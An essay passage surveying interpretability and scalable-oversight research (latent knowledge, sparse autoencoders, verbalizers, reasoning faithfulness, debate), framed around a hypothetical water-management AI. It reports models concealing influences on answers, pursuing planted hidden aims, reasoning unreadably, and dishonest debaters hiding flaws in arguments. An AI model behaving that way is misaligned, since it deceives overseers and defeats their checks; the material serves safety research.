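2. Change the picture very slightly until an ordinary network classifies it as a cat. To a person it still looks like the same dog.
3. Label it "cat", and do the same with the rest of the training pictures.
4. Train a new network on these apparently mislabeled pictures alone.
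5. Test the new network on ordinary, unaltered pictures.

"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" tested networks on a standard collection of small pictures in ten categories, where guessing would be right 10 percent of the time. A network trained normally got 95.3 percent right. One trained on pictures with tiny changes and randomly chosen labels got 63.3 percent. In a stricter version, each category had its own fixed wrong label, so that all the dogs might be labeled cats. Anything visible in the pictures would then teach the network the wrong answer, but it still got 43.7 percent right. The tiny changes to the dogs must have contained something that real cats have.

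This also explains why an altered picture that fools one network often fools others. Networks with different designs learn many of the same non-robust features, so machines can converge on features that people don't share. The original network's adversarial examples most often fooled the designs that had learned the most from the mislabeled pictures.

Ilyas and colleagues conclude that as long as a network relies on such features, we can't expect explanations of it to be both faithful and meaningful to people. This goes further than their definition, which concerns tiny changes and does not mention understanding. People can't see ultraviolet light, but they have the concept of it. Similarly, they could describe a faint pattern in pixel brightness with numbers, enlarge it and study it. The experiment shows that networks use information we can't see, but we might be able to understand that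 information if somebody made it visible.

In *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021), a network that could learn only from non-robust features did much better than chance on pictures where only robust features were useful, which suggests that networks learn the two kinds together. Non-robust features may therefore make more sense than the noise-like changes suggest. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes adversarial examples that use non-robust features from those that exploit a blind spot in one network. The older view that adversarial examples are faults seems right about some of them.

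### Artifacts and real patterns

A feature can help with prediction without being a real property of the thing in the picture. Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, gives the example of a lens flare, which indicates where the light came from but is partly a product of the camera. Buckner calls such features artifacts and asks whether non-robust features are artifacts of the way networks process pictures. They might instead be like the colors of some birds' plumage, which look dull to us but vivid to other birds, whose eyes have an extra kind of color receptor.

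Our own sense of what is real can't settle whether a machine's categories predict less well than ours. The philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue" for things that are green before a certain date or blue after it. Every green emerald found before that date is also grue, so it is hard to say why we should expect later emeralds to be green rather than grue. W. V. Quine answered that evolution gave us a sense of similarity that served our ancestors well. Buckner replies that this gives us some reason to trust "green", but no reason to think that a machine's very different categories would predict less well, especially for things our ancestors never needed to predict, such as how a protein folds. In its first competition, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold beat the best existing models on 40 of 43 test proteins. Buckner speculates that such networks may rely on complicated patterns, spread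 along the whole protein, that people can't grasp.

Buckner suggests three ways to find out whether a feature is an artifact. Researchers can look for its cause in the network's design, as they did when some image generators kept producing checkerboard patterns. They can check whether very different methods find the same feature. They can also try to change the feature and see what else changes. For example, a forest on Buckner's cycling route reliably brought on a visual disturbance like those that accompany migraines. The disturbance was a perfect sign of being in that forest, but treating it with medicine would not have changed the forest.

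*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) applied something like the second method and found that non-robust features extracted from networks trained on labeled pictures were much less useful to networks that learn without labels. This makes it look more likely that the features are artifacts of the training method, at least in these picture collections.

The board could use the same methods on K. It could have other teams train different networks on the river's records and see whether any of them found K. If the operators had a way to change K, they could also check whether changing it prevented shortages. Success would be strong evidence that K was a real state of the river.

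### A network that adds with waves

A network's method can look alien and still turn out to be intelligible. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small network to add numbers modulo 113, that is, to give the remainder after dividing their sum by 113, without giving it a method for doing so. They used 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers for training. The network at first only memorized those pairs, but after about 10,000 passes through them it began to get nearly all the others right too.

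Its method is easier to follow with 7 in place of 113. Then 5 + 4 = 9, and the remainder is 2. Imagine a clock face with seven hours, from 0 to 6. The network does the following:

1. It turns each number into a position on the clock. The angle for 5 is 2π × 5/7, or about 257 degrees, and the angle for 4 is about 206 degrees. It stores the cosine and sine of each angle, which are the coordinates of the position.
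2. It combines them using a rule from school trigonometry, cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*, and a similar rule for sines. This gives the position for 5 + 4.
3. For each possible answer *c*, it turns the clock back by *c* hours and takes the cosine, which is cos(2π(5 + 4 − *c*)/7). The cosine is largest when the hand is back at 0.
4. It gives the answer with the highest score.

| Answer *c* | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
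|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |

The correct answer, 2, scores highest, but *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that the answers on either side also score well. On a 113-hour clock, they would score 0.998, against 1 for the correct answer. The network deals with this by using several clocks that run at different speeds and adding up their scores. With two more seven-hour clocks, one twice as fast and one three times as fast, the correct answer scores 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 and every wrong answer scores −0.5. The real network used five speeds. When Nanda and colleagues removed those five from its calculations, it did no better than guessing, and when they removed all the other speeds, it did slightly better than before.

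Few people would think of adding whole numbers with waves, but the mathematics is old, and the researchers recognized the method because they already knew it. Someone who had never heard of sines and cosines would have seen the network's activations as columns of numbers that rose and fell for no apparent reason. That person might have concluded that the method was beyond human concepts, even though teenagers learn about sines and cosines at school.

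The example also shows that more than one method can make a network perfectly accurate. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes other researchers' finding that different training settings lead to a different method, which they nicknamed the "pizza" in contrast to the "clock", and that one network can use both. Another group had extended the clock explanation to networks that combine rearrangements of a list, but a later team examined networks trained in the same way and found a different mechanism. So even for very small networks, experts can propose an elegant explanation that doesn't match what the network actually does.

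Larger systems are harder to interpret than this network, which had a single layer. The researchers also knew the correct answer to every sum and had a complete theory of remainders to compare the network with. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 review of the field, still treated networks like this one as the most complete demonstration of how researchers can track a mechanism while it forms. The water board's engineers would have a much larger network and no complete theory of the river. If they failed to make sense of K, the concept they lacked might be one that no human mind could hold, or it might be one that humans can understand, like the cosine.

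## Putting machine representations into words

Engineers who can't interpret a network's activations could train a program to explain them in English. People would then have to judge the explanations, which can sound right without accurately describing the activations.

### Training a system to answer questions

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, describes this difficulty. Christiano and colleagues imagine a model that predicts what a set of cameras will show, and a planning program that picks the actions whose predicted pictures look best. Some actions would tamper with the cameras so that the pictures looked fine whatever happened. The model might represent the tampering, since it affects the pictures, but nobody could detect it by looking at them. They call such information latent knowledge and ask how people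 could train the model to report it.

Suppose the water system's engineers train a second program, a "reporter", to read the system's activations and answer questions such as "Is the north gate stuck?" They use past days when they knew the answer, and they adjust the reporter whenever it gets one wrong. At least two very different reporters would get every answer right:

- A translator puts into English what the system represents about the gate.
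- A mimic predicts what the engineers would believe after looking at their gauges, and gives that as its answer.

The translator and the mimic agree on every training day because the engineers were right on all of them. They disagree when a broken gauge has misled the engineers, which is when the board most needs the truth. A post on the blog Astral Codex Ten points out that even a flawless list of answers gives an AI no reason to tell people the truth rather than what they already believe. A list with mistakes is worse because it favors the mimic, since the translator loses marks whenever it gives the true answer and the engineers gave a wrong one.

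The translator may also be harder to learn. A reporter can find the system's pattern for a stuck gate if the system sorts days much as engineers do. If it represents the river in very different terms, translation needs complicated rules, but the engineers' beliefs about their gauges are no harder to predict. Training would therefore be most likely to produce a mimic for concepts like K. How often this would happen depends on how far machine representations converge with ours.

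*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* describes an experiment on an easier version of the problem, in which the researchers already knew the right answers and every question was in human terms. They trained language models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. They then trained linear probes, simple classifiers that take a weighted sum of the activations, to tell true answers from false ones. The probes usually found the right answer whatever the model wrote, and the best kind recovered 89 percent of the performance that models lost when Bob appeared. This is good evidence that a model can represent an answer it doesn't give.

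### Sparse autoencoders and their labels

A probe finds only what researchers have thought to look for. Researchers use sparse autoencoders to search a network without a list of concepts. They assume that a network represents more concepts than it has units, so that each concept is a pattern across many units and the patterns add up. The method works like this:

1. Take the activations at one point in a text, a list of perhaps 4,000 numbers called *h*.
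2. Turn *h* into a much longer list, *f*, of perhaps 100,000 numbers, nearly all of them zero. Each place in the list is a "feature".
3. Multiply each feature's number by a fixed pattern of activations that belongs to the feature, and add up the results. This gives a reconstruction of *h*, called *ĥ*.
4. Adjust the whole procedure to make ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + λ(*f*₁ + *f*₂ + …) as small as possible. The first part is the error in the reconstruction, and the second is a penalty for using many features at once. The number λ sets how much the penalty counts.

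An autoencoder can have millions of features, and they still need names. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* describes a way to automate this. A language model reads passages that strongly activate a feature and writes a label, such as "mentions of flooding". Another model can then use the label to predict which new passages will activate the feature, and the label's score depends on how accurate those predictions are. The paper introduces five ways of scoring labels.

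A high score doesn't guarantee that the network learned the concept the label describes. Autoencoders trained on networks with random connections can also produce features that look interpretable. Some labels may therefore describe patterns in the text that any network would pass along.

The reconstruction also leaves something out. In 2024 OpenAI trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4. When the researchers replaced GPT-4's activations with the reconstructions, it predicted text only as well as a model trained with about a tenth of the computing power used to train GPT-4, so what the features missed evidently mattered. The missing part might have been many faint but ordinary concepts, or it might have included something like K. We can't tell which from the size of the error.

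### Two features for green

A label can fit a feature's activity perfectly and still give the wrong reason for the model's answer. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reports an example in which researchers asked a model for the color of grass. Two features were active on the word "green", had similar example passages, and made similar words more likely. Someone reading their labels would have wrongly concluded that both features led the model to answer "green".

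The researchers then suppressed the features one at a time. Suppressing the first changed nothing, but suppressing the second changed the answer to "red". The first feature turned out to be about the codes that programmers use for colors. When the researchers asked for the code for green with that feature suppressed, the model gave the code for blue.

They also tested whether an AI could tell such features apart. They collected ten groups of three to five similar features and had Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.7 rank the features in each group, only one of which affected the answer to a given question. A score of 0 would mean that it always ranked the right feature first, and guessing would average 0.5. When it saw only the passages that most activated each feature, which are the usual evidence for a label, it scored 0.457, hardly better than guessing. It scored 0.355 when it also saw the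 words each feature promoted and the later features each one influenced.

A label such as "risk of cracks in the dam" would reassure the water board if the feature it describes was active on the day the system ordered the reservoir drained. The engineers should suppress the feature and see whether the system still gives that order.

### Describing activations in sentences

A few words can't say much about how several ideas fit together, so researchers have also trained models to describe activations at greater length. In *LatentQA*, a model learns to answer open-ended questions about another model's activations. Training it requires activations for which somebody already knows the right answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, found a way to do without them:

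1. Make two copies of the model under study.
2. Give the first copy, the verbalizer, the activations from one point in a text, and have it write a description of a few paragraphs.
3. Give the second copy, the reconstructor, only the description, and have it try to reproduce the activations.
4. Reward the verbalizer for descriptions that lead to a close reconstruction, and train the reconstructor to get closer.

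They measure success as 1 − (average ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²) ÷ (average ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²), where *h̄* is the average of all the activations. The score is 0 if the reconstructions are no more accurate than using the average every time, and 1 if they are perfect. Their verbalizers scored between 0.6 and 0.8, so the descriptions left out between a fifth and two-fifths of the variation.

This score doesn't require the descriptions to make sense to people, and in some early experiments they turned into garbled text while the score went up. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues prevented this by first training both copies on readable summaries, which they got by asking Claude to imagine what a language model would be "thinking" as it read a passage. That kept the text readable, but it also means that a verbalizer starts out imitating plausible guesses.

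A verbalizer's readable English could also contain a hidden code, perhaps in the order of its points. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked for this by reordering the points, paraphrasing the descriptions and translating them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the information was probably in the meaning of the words.

Researchers tested whether descriptions of a model's activations identified causes of its output by asking Claude Opus 4.6 to complete a rhyme about someone who saw a carrot "and had to grab it". The description of the activations at the end of that first line already mentioned "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse and the carrots to cheese in the description, turned both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's activations. About half the time, the model's next line then ended in "mouse" or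 "house" instead of "rabbit", though some of the lines were odd.

The same description quoted a line about a white jacket that appeared nowhere in the prompt. Invented details like this were common. Claims were more reliable when they concerned the general theme of a text or recurred at several points in it. Deleting a true claim also usually harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one. But researchers can tell which claims are true only when the claims are about the text, which they can read. They have no similar way to check a claim about what the model was planning. The verbalizer is also a capable language model, so it might infer something that the activations don't contain and report it as if they did.

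Descriptions can still help people find things they would otherwise miss. In one test, Anthropic gave an AI auditor a model trained to pursue a hidden aim. The aim led the model to put chocolate in recipes, among other odd habits. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the auditor discovered the aim 12 to 15 percent of the time with the descriptions and less than 3 percent with other tools.

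If engineers could train a verbalizer for the water system, the board could use the reconstruction score as evidence about K. Descriptions that left out K would produce worse reconstructions on K days than on other days. If years of training never closed that gap, the engineers would have some reason to think that K was hard to put into words. They could not conclude that putting K into words was impossible, because the descriptions have a length limit, and some information may be in a form that the verbalizer can't express even though people have the concept. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues mention hidden triggers, which are phrases that set off a planted behavior. A model may be unable to describe these triggers even though other tools can detect them.

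### Single neurons

Until recently, most researchers thought that a network's individual units, or neurons, responded to too many unrelated things to be labeled. A neuron in one well-known image model responded to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. In 2023, an OpenAI project could interpret only about 1.7 percent of a language model's neurons, even by its most generous measure. Such results were a large part of the argument for using sparse autoencoders.

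Nick Cammarata, who started that project and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, changed his mind in 2026. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately and estimates that about 90 percent of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. Another 7 percent or so have two related jobs, and he doesn't yet understand 2 to 4 percent. He thinks that when a neuron's job had grown, researchers often mistook the result for a muddle. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy", and later the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

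These percentages depend on what counts as one job. Cammarata describes a neuron for the *Titanic* that also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Someone could count that as one job or three, and he warns against treating the percentages as precise.

His colleagues tested neuron labels more strictly in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026). AI agents experimented on neurons in a related model and wrote a short description of each. Given a description, another model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95 percent accuracy. This is a fairly easy test, since a neuron for Colorado would probably pass it with the label "American states". Two further tests were harder. In one, researchers switched a neuron off and replaced it with the behavior its description predicted, which repaired 73 percent of the repairable damage.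 In the other, the agents used the descriptions to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion words and word fragments, which would be difficult with a label that was merely plausible.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, reached a similar conclusion at Anthropic by looking at what neurons do instead of what activates them. Whenever a neuron fires, it adds a fixed pattern to the information that passes to later layers. One neuron in the model Llama 3.1 fires for a question about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases, it pushes the model toward "John". Its automatic label, which described when the neuron fired, didn't mention the name. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in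 at most about 1 percent of the cases they sampled.

Earlier in the year, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) had shown in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a model's computations can be described with about as few neurons as autoencoder features. Neurons are part of the model itself, so using them avoids the information lost when an autoencoder reconstructs the model's activations. However, Shone and Dunlap report in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that neurons usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained for that task.

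So many neurons take part in a model's decision that being able to read each one doesn't make the decision readable. Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92 percent of the neuron activations they tested, and the model became only 2.9 percent worse at predicting text. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same limit on lost performance to 23 models. Larger models needed more neurons, though a smaller share of their total. Google's smallest Gemma 3 model needed about 14,000 neurons for each word or word fragment, and the largest needed about 286,000. Reading a label for each of those 286,000 neurons, at one per second, would take about 79 hours.

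The findings also come from models trained on human writing, and the neurons of a network trained only on river data might be harder to label. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, raises a related worry that the results depend on the text researchers use for testing, but one purpose of interpretability is to predict what a model will do in new situations. Even in Qwen3-32B, nobody knows whether explaining the 2 to 4 percent of neurons that Cammarata can't explain would take better tools or a concept that people lack. K could also be a combination of neurons that each have a good label.

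### Coining new words

All these labels and descriptions use words that people already have. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) think that researchers need new ones. They assume that people and machines divide up the world differently, even where the two seem to agree. In 2017 OpenAI researchers found a neuron that tracked whether a review was positive and called it the "sentiment neuron". The name suggests that the machine has our idea of sentiment, and people who expect to find human ideas in a network tend to accept such names too easily. A new word would remind them that the machine's idea may differ from ours.

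Hewitt and colleagues also think that words help people find a useful level of detail. A complete record of a network's arithmetic is too detailed to use, while the statement that AlphaZero will give up material for a positional advantage is true but too vague to predict much. The words that stay in use in a language apply often enough to be worth learning and are still specific enough to be informative.

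Researchers tried teaching a language model new words. The model represents each word that enters the network with a list of numbers called an embedding. They added one new embedding without changing the rest of the model. They then gave the model prompts containing the new word, each paired with a preferred response and a rejected one, and adjusted the embedding until the word made preferred responses more likely.

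For the first word, they asked Gemma for answers of 400 to 600 or 600 to 1,000 words, using the new word in place of "ensure". Gemma never met these limits on the test questions when the prompt used "ensure", but it met them much more often with the new word.

The second word was meant to make a model's answers more varied. Suppose a model has to guess the correct number from 1 to 9. Random guessing finds it within 10 tries 69 percent of the time (1 − (8/9)¹⁰), and within 40 tries more than 99 percent of the time. Gemma nearly always guessed 5 or 7, so it had only about a 20 percent chance of finding it within 100 tries. The new word made its guesses much more varied.

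Length and variety are human concepts, so in these experiments people were teaching the machine. Hewitt and colleagues also tried to learn a concept from the machine, using a word for whatever Gemma itself rated as a good answer. A request for an extremely "good" tiramisu recipe produced one in rich, effusive language. When they asked for an extremely "not good" one, the model refused to provide unsafe recipes, which is consistent with the low ratings it tends to give refusals. The model's ratings differed only slightly, averaging 3.8 out of 5 for its "good" answers and 3.2 for its "not good" answers. Once we have seen the answers, the existing words "effusive" and "refuses" describe them quite well.

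Hewitt and colleagues consider the objection that existing words are enough because people can describe any new idea by combining old ones. They concede that ordinary language may be able to describe any concept, though the description might be long and cumbersome. They reply that communication would suffer if people had to describe a house every time they mentioned one, and that people couldn't then form words like "houseboat". This is a good argument for coining words, but the paper's title sounds stronger than the position it defends. If a long description is always possible, machine concepts without a human name are at most inexpressible in practice.

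They don't try to prove that such a description always exists. A new word would not settle this either, since the board could use the word "K" for years without understanding it. Later in 2025, Hewitt, Kim and others asked models to explain their new words in ordinary language, then replaced each word in the prompt with its explanation and checked whether the effect was the same. This is a useful test of whether an explanation is faithful, because it doesn't depend on how sensible the explanation sounds. Some of the substitutes that worked were ordinary words that seemed to people unrelated to the concept, so a phrase can evidently have the right effect on a model without telling a person anything about the concept.

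### What models write when they reason

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, which seems to make translation unnecessary. A model passes each word through a fixed number of layers, so it can carry out only a limited number of steps in a row before it produces the next word. For a longer calculation, it has to write down intermediate results and read them back. When a problem is too hard to solve without doing this, the written reasoning should contain much of what produced the answer.

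On easier problems, a model's written output can leave out something that influenced its answer. In an experiment by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, a user asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but the instructions included a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The reward did appear in descriptions of the model's activations. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in those descriptions and edited the activations to match, the model gave odd numbers much more often, showing that the formula had influenced its answers.

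Written reasoning can also be correct without determining the answer the model gives. In another case, Claude repeatedly calculated that the answer to a problem was 24 but each time gave it as 48. A reader who saw only the calculation would have expected Claude to answer 24.

Models seem to be getting better at reasoning without writing it out. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and that OpenAI found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. This is one reason Anthropic's interpretability team has moved from trying to explain whole networks toward detecting particular problems inside them. Google DeepMind's team announced a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

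*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, by Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, argues that some of what goes on inside a model may never be available for it to write about. The researchers estimated which concepts a model was ready to put into words by measuring how its activations affected later output across many contexts. According to MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026), the paper concludes that a privileged set of representations is available for reports and deliberate reasoning, while most processing stays automatic and inaccessible. Much the same is true of people, who can't report most of their own mental processing.

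### When reasoning leaves ordinary language

Models start with readable reasoning because they learn from human writing. If developers then reward only correct answers, nothing in the reward keeps the text readable. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that the reasoning of R1-Zero, a model it had trained in roughly this way, mixed languages and was often hard to read. When the company added a reward for staying in one language, the text became easier to follow, but the model did slightly worse on its tasks. Later that year OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, published reasoning in which the model o3 used words such as "watchers" and "disclaim" in peculiar ways.

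These departures are mild, because a person who speaks both languages can read a mixture of them, and the ordinary words around the odd ones give clues to their meaning. Further training could produce shorthand that is much harder to follow, as the garbled descriptions in Anthropic's early experiments suggest. Even then, the engineers could study the text and change a word to see what happened.

If a model reasoned in its activations, there would also be no written reasoning to read. In 2024 Shibo Hao and colleagues at Meta trained a language model that could, at some steps, take its final activations as the next input instead of choosing a word. They found that these activations could represent several possible next steps at once, whereas a written sentence usually expresses only one. This helped on problems where the model had to search among alternatives.

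A list of activations can also hold far more information than a word. Choosing one word from a vocabulary of 100,000 conveys at most about 17 bits, since 2¹⁷ is roughly 131,000, while a list of 4,000 activations with 16 bits each can hold 64,000 bits. The model would probably use only a small part of that capacity, but it would no longer have to fit each intermediate result into a word. It might therefore keep finer distinctions than any word makes, and nothing would push it to use steps that people have names for.

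Engineers would then depend on tools like the verbalizer to follow the reasoning at all. These tools currently take too much computation to use everywhere. A verbalizer writes about 500 tokens (words or word fragments) to describe the activations at one point, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every point in a text longer than about 10,000 tokens.

If the water system reasoned in activations, it would write any justification for draining the reservoir separately, after deciding. To check whether that justification was faithful, the engineers would have to reconstruct the decision from the activations, and descriptions as good as the ones for Claude would still leave out at least a fifth of the variation in those activations.

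## Explaining in layers

If the water system has to write its justification separately from its reasoning, the board can at least choose the form. It could ask for a layered explanation, which starts with a page of ten sentences. Each sentence is expanded into another page of ten, and so on down to statements that a person can check directly, such as a gauge reading or a single multiplication.

Six levels of such pages would end in a million statements. Nobody on the board could read them all, but a member who doubted one sentence on the first page could follow it to the bottom by reading five more pages. Other readers could divide up the rest. Nobody would have to take in more than a page at a time, so people would not need to be universal explainers in Deutsch's sense. The method requires that every reason can be divided into pieces small enough for a person to judge. Sam Bowman, an AI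 researcher, described a similar hope in the talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, that whenever we rely on a system's answer, it should ultimately rest on something a human fully understood.

### Dividing a question among many people

Factored cognition means solving a hard problem by splitting it into tasks so small that each worker needs to know little about the rest. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, turned this idea into a way of training AI, which they called iterated amplification. It works roughly like this:

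1. A person splits a hard question into easier ones, asks a model to answer those, and combines the answers.
2. Engineers train the model to give the combined answer directly.
3. The person uses the improved model to tackle harder questions, and the engineers repeat the process.

On the podcast AXRP (2021), the AI researcher Beth Barnes described the result as a model that imitates a growing tree of people. After one round, it imitates a person with assistants, and after two, a person whose assistants have assistants. If everyone has ten assistants, the sixth level of assistants contains a million people. The trained model can answer without consulting the tree, but someone who doubts an answer could ask it to answer the smaller questions too. Christiano and colleagues showed that the method could learn complex behavior on algorithmic problems, which divide into smaller problems much more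 neatly than most questions about rivers do.

Ought (2020), a research organization, tested whether people could judge an argument one piece at a time. An expert read a film review and made a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert supported the claim with smaller claims, and supported those with short quotations from the review. A second expert added quotations that counted against these claims. Each judge then saw one step of the argument and estimated how likely it was to hold, without seeing the review or the other steps. If the judges found any step implausible, the original claim counted as false.

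People who saw only the claims guessed right on 20 out of 51. With arguments two levels deep, the method accepted 11 of 49 claims, of which 10 were true, but it rejected 14 of the 24 true claims. Ought chose the settings for this result after seeing the data, and with another setting only 60 percent of the accepted claims were true. Judges disagreed widely about the same step, so the experiment shows only that the method can work a little better than guessing.

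The mistakes are more informative than the scores. One false claim was that a film was about high-school activists, based on quotations describing the characters as "kids" and "brats". Anyone who read the whole review would have realized they were immature adults, since one was a college graduate, but the evidence was scattered and hard to fit into a short quotation. Another review praised a film in a paragraph about its heroine's bad day, including a smoke-belching truck and a stranger who gave away the plot of her book. The paragraph as a whole was clearly favorable, but no single sentence in it said much about whether the film was good.

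Ought expected larger trees to help with such cases. They probably would, but every summary in a layered explanation can lose something in this way, and the loss may not be visible in the summary itself. An expert can notice the loss in a film review by reading the whole text, but nobody could read all million statements about the reservoir to check whether the first page summarizes them fairly.

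### Debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes having a second system look for what the first one left out. Two AI systems answer a question and then take turns making short statements, each trying to win. A human judge decides which system said the most useful true things. Suppose the question is where to go on vacation, and the systems are called Alice and Bob. Alice says Alaska, and Bob says Bali, which is warmer. Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited one takes only two weeks. They continue until one of them has no answer that would change the judge's mind.

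The full reason for the right answer is the tree of all possible points and replies, which is far too large to show. The judge sees a single path through it. If both debaters are strong, that path is evidence about the whole tree, because each of them would have taken a better path if there had been one. Similarly, an amateur who can't evaluate any of the moves in a game between two Go professionals can still tell from the final score who is probably better. The method assumes that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues say needs testing.

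They also proved a theorem about how much a limited judge could settle in this way. Computer scientists sort yes-or-no questions by the resources needed to answer them:

- P contains the questions a computer can answer in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length.
- NP contains those for which a computer can check a proof of "yes" in such a time, though finding the proof may take much longer.
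- PSPACE contains those a computer can answer using an amount of memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, however long it takes. For example, it includes whether the first player can force a win in a board game with a limited number of moves.

A judge who can answer only questions in P can check one adviser's proofs and so settle questions in NP. If two perfect debaters argue before the same judge, the judge can settle any question in PSPACE, probably a far larger class.

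Suppose Alice says that a simulation of the river, run for a million steps, ends with enough water for the taps in September, and Bob says it doesn't. Alice has to state what the river looks like after 500,000 steps. If her final answer is wrong, she must have made an error in the first half or the second, and Bob says which. She then states what the river looks like at the midpoint of that half, and they keep halving. After 20 rounds they disagree about a single step, and the judge checks it. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) proved in *Debate is efficient with your time* that the judge has to inspect very little of the debate. If a circuit of a trillion logic gates can compute the answer, about 43 bits are enough.

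This would make most of what is inexpressible in practice checkable, but real rivers involve chance. Irving and colleagues point out that if each step of the simulation includes some randomness, a dishonest debater can choose the random events so that every step looks plausible but the whole run is extremely unlikely. They had no natural fix for this. The theorem also assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and that the judge never gets the last step wrong.

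### Flaws that neither debater can find

Barnes and Paul Christiano tested debate by having people argue about physics problems. They reported in *Debate update* (2020) that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal flaw that was very hard to locate. They called this the problem of obfuscated arguments.

Suppose the dam is unsound and a dishonest debater wants to prove that it is sound. The debater picks a related claim that is about as likely to be true as false, say that the water pressure under the dam is normal, and argues:

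1. The pressure under the dam is normal.
2. If the pressure is normal, the dam is sound.

Since the dam is unsound, exactly one of these two statements is false. If the pressure is normal, the second is false; otherwise, the first is. The honest debater knows that one is false but doesn't know which to attack. The dishonest debater then defends each statement with two more built in the same way. After ten rounds there are 1,024 statements and only one is false, so a judge who checks one at random will almost certainly find it correct.

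The honest debater may also need a long argument, and the dishonest one can say that it must contain a mistake somewhere. The judge then sees two complicated arguments in which every step that anyone checks seems fine. Barnes and Christiano concluded that we can trust a long argument only if we can still search all of it or if it would survive a few errors, and they thought many important decisions couldn't be justified by either kind.

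An expert might still notice that the argument was suspicious. But Barnes explained in a reply to readers that the expert's reason might be something like having solved many physics problems and feeling that this approach would get messy. That is hard to prove to a layperson in a debate.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes a debate in which nobody has to find the flaw. One system, the prover, splits its claim into parts, and the other, the estimator, estimates how likely each part is to be true. The prover then has to pick a part where the estimate is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. Its reward grows with the size of the error. If the prover has hidden one flaw among 100 parts and doesn't know where it is, the estimator can say that one part is false and give each part a 1 percent chance of being the false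 one. Whichever part the prover picks, the estimate is probably off by only one percentage point, so the prover gains almost nothing.

This protects the judge from accepting a bad argument, but it also makes the judge reject some good ones. An honest prover can be sure of winning only with a stable argument, meaning one whose conclusion doesn't change much when the probabilities of its parts change slightly. A July 2026 revision corrected an error in how the proof defined stability. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou describe the first full trial of the method with language models and report that the incentives were misaligned in practice. Even if the method worked perfectly, the board could learn that it shouldn't rely on an argument without learning what was wrong with it.

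### Thousands of weak considerations

A decision can also rest on many considerations that each matter little alone. Suppose the system has detected 1,000 independent signs that the dam will fail, each of which raises the odds by 1 percent. Together they multiply the odds by 1.01¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 21,000. The case for draining the reservoir is overwhelming, but a debate that follows one path ends at a single sign, which would hardly persuade anyone.

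Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, work out when sampling can deal with this. In their example, Alice says that a claim is true because most of the published papers on it are correct and support it. If she says that two-thirds do when fewer than half do, at least a quarter of the papers she counts must be false examples. Bob then has at least a one in four chance of catching her out by checking one of her papers at random, and ten picks raise this to about 94 percent (1 − 0.75¹⁰). But if she says that 50 papers out of 99 support the claim, a single bad paper would overturn the majority, and Bob would have to check all 50. Li and colleagues let Bob win by showing that an argument is this sensitive.

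If checking a paper means breaking it into further claims, the chance of reaching a lie shrinks with each level. With a one in four chance at each of five levels, Bob finds the lie in about one of every 1,024 debates. That is many debates, but far fewer than the 9.5 billion statements at the bottom of a tree that splits into 99 at each of five levels. Li and colleagues also prove that no method can do substantially better if it treats human judgment as a black box, using only the answers it gives.

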